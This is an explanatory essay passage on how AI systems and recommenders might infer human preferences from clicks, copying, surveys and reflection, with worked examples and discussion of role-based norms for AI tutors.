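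The choice of anchor also determines what "value" means. Milli and colleagues decided against using favourites, because people sometimes favourite a tweet to bookmark it or to end a conversation. They used "See less often" instead, but someone who replies furiously to a political tweet may not want to see fewer tweets like it, so the model can count the argument as valuable. Epstein and colleagues later found that the posts people replied to on X had little to do with their stated values. Both results could be right, since people may want to keep having arguments that go against their values. A company that anchored its model on whether people were glad to have seen a post might give replies much less weight.

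### People who like an answer and do nothing

Few chatbot users press the thumbs-up button, but some copy an answer into a document, which suggests that they liked it. Not copying it shows much less. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, therefore estimate separately whether a user likes an answer and whether she is inclined to react to answers of that kind:

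P(copy) = P(like) × P(react).

Suppose users like 60% of a chatbot's factual answers and copy half of the ones they like. They like 80% of its conversational replies but copy only 5% of the ones they like. So they copy 30% of the factual answers and 4% of the conversational replies. If engineers treated every uncopied answer as a failure, they would train the chatbot towards factual answers, which users like less.

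Using both probabilities, the engineers can calculate that the probability a user liked an uncopied factual answer is 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.7, or 43%. For an uncopied conversational reply, it is 0.8 × 0.95 / 0.96, or 79%. The reward model counts each uncopied answer as liked in that proportion, and updates its estimates of both probabilities throughout training.

On a dataset about the safety of AI answers, this method accounted for 79% of the variation in the labels, compared with 55% when the researchers treated silence as dislike. However, they used labels they already had to simulate the copying.

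Real copying would be harder to interpret. If users copy 4% of answers, they might like 80% and copy 5% of those, or like 5% and copy 80% of those. Wang and colleagues prove that their method is unbiased only if it correctly estimates which answers users liked without reacting to them. They also assume that people copy only answers they like, so if a teacher copied a bad answer to show her class, the method would count it as one she liked. A company could reduce both problems by asking a small random sample of users whether they had liked the answer.

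### Wanted and unwanted videos

The man who watches videos until two makes mistakes that nearly all go in the same direction, so they aren't just noise. Kleinberg and colleagues explain such behaviour by modelling the user as two selves, an impulsive one that keeps scrolling and a deliberate one that wants to stop. The model shows why longer sessions can leave him worse off.

Let v be the average value of a video he wants, and W the value of the time it takes. After each video there is a chance q that his deliberate self still wants another, so it wants 1/(1 − q) videos on average. As before, p is the chance that a video pulls him straight into the next, which adds p/(1 − p) unwanted videos on average, each costing him W. So

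average session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p).

The term p/(1 − p) makes the session longer but the benefit smaller. Raising q also lengthens the session, but makes him better off if v is greater than W.

Engagement can also be a poor guide to benefit when nobody is acting on impulse. Suppose a woman wants to mend a tap, and the time each video takes is worth 1 to her. If two good videos worth 4 each show her how, she gains 6. If she needs ten vague ones worth 1.5 each, she gains only 5 but stays five times as long. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement can fall short of maximising benefit only if the content is harder to stop watching, or if it holds people's interest for longer but is worth less per item. When videos are easy to stop watching and about equally valuable, engagement is a reasonable guide.

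A platform can find out which situation it is in by combining its records with a survey. Suppose a user wants two videos a night on average but watches six. The number of unwanted videos, four, equals p/(1 − p), so p is 0.8. The platform could also ask people how satisfied they were after sessions of different lengths. If v is 4 and W is 1, this user is 3.8 better off on average after a four-video session, but only 0.3 better off after a ten-video one. A fairly small survey could reveal this pattern, and the platform would then have reason to rely less on session length.

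However, the platform shouldn't simply minimise unwanted viewing, because someone who never opens the app does no unwanted viewing at all. Some videos may be both more enjoyable and harder to stop watching, in which case a little unwanted viewing could be worth it.

The survey works only if the user's deliberate self answers it. A user who feels guilty about watching anything might say she had wanted no videos, and the platform would wrongly count all six as unwanted.

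### Letting one source overrule another

A designer could instead adopt a simple rule that considered judgments override clicks. If the man set his blocker in the daytime, it stays on at midnight, however eagerly he taps the screen. He can understand the rule in advance, and a platform can't get round it by making its videos harder to resist.

The rule works badly when the click reflects something that the judgment left out. Suppose a woman tells a news app that she wants serious foreign coverage, then skips every article about the war her family fled. An app that kept showing her those articles would follow her instruction but misunderstand what she wanted.

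There may also be more than two levels to rank. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) distinguish immediate urges, practical goals, long-term commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values. In a July 2026 version, they acknowledge that it is unclear which level should be authoritative. Always favoring the most abstract level wouldn't help much. A woman who values both health and family can't tell from those values alone whether to spend Sunday morning running or visiting her mother.

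Kanwal and Tran would judge an AI system by how it changes people's preferences over time, and one of their tests is whether people endorse the changes on reflection. This approach still gives priority to reflection, but uses it to judge how preferences develop rather than each click.

Stuart Armstrong, who showed with Mindermann how little behaviour alone can reveal, argues that choosing between sources is itself a value judgment. In ordinary life, the sources roughly agree. Someone who regrets eating at a restaurant usually says so and doesn't go back. Armstrong compares the sources to a thermometer and a barometer in a town that has only sunny days and snowstorms, where people can tell the weather from either one. In more varied weather, the two would often disagree. A powerful AI system might likewise put people in circumstances where the usual signs of what they value no longer agree.

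Suppose a woman finds an AI companion so absorbing that she gradually stops seeing her friends. She chooses it every evening, says she is happy and regrets nothing. The prospect would have horrified her a year earlier. More data about her choices and feelings wouldn't settle whether the companion has been good for her, because someone first has to decide whether her earlier or present judgment should count.

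Everyday cases also require some of this kind of judgment. A footballer who has taken a bribe to lose isn't showing that he dislikes winning, and a defendant's statements in court may not reveal what he really thinks. Most people know to discount such evidence, but it is hard to write a rule that covers every case.

Armstrong worries that reflection might change people before they notice how it can go wrong, so even long reflection might not lead them to correct for it. He concludes that AI developers need a theory of what human values are. Developers could instead try to keep people in familiar circumstances, where the sources of evidence agree, but that would also rule out welcome changes such as the end of extreme poverty.

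### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should follow norms suited to their social roles, and that everyone with a stake in a system should help negotiate its norms. Suppose a pupil tells an AI tutor that he wants to understand algebra, but keeps asking for the answers to his homework. A tutor that follows the norms of good teaching gives him a hint, and doesn't have to work out which of his two wishes is the real one to do so.

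Under this proposal, an AI companion or medical adviser would follow different norms from an AI tutor. Developers could still train systems on preferences for narrow tasks, where people are willing to weigh everything on a single scale. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think preferences can't be the target for a general assistant, because people's preferences change over time and vary with context. When people disagree about how a system should behave, the researchers favour norms that everyone could agree to over adding up everyone's preferences.

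The best reply in defense of preferences is that choosing good norms requires knowing what people prefer. Anyone negotiating the tutor's norms would have to find out what pupils, parents and teachers care about, using the same conflicting evidence. Established norms can also be bad, and preferences can help show this. If doctors agreed to hide serious diagnoses from their patients, a strong argument against that norm would be that patients want to know.

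Developers can also use preferences to improve a system before anyone has agreed on what the ideal one would be. They can compare two versions of the tutor, keep the one that pupils and parents complain about less, and then work on the remaining complaints. This partly answers Armstrong, since people can often recognise an improvement without a theory of human values. The method works less well for the woman with the companion because she has no complaints.

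The reply shows that preferences are necessary evidence, but not that an AI system should always try to satisfy them. A school could forbid the tutor to write a pupil's essay, even if the pupil would ask for that every time, and still let him choose whether to practise fractions with pizzas or football scores.
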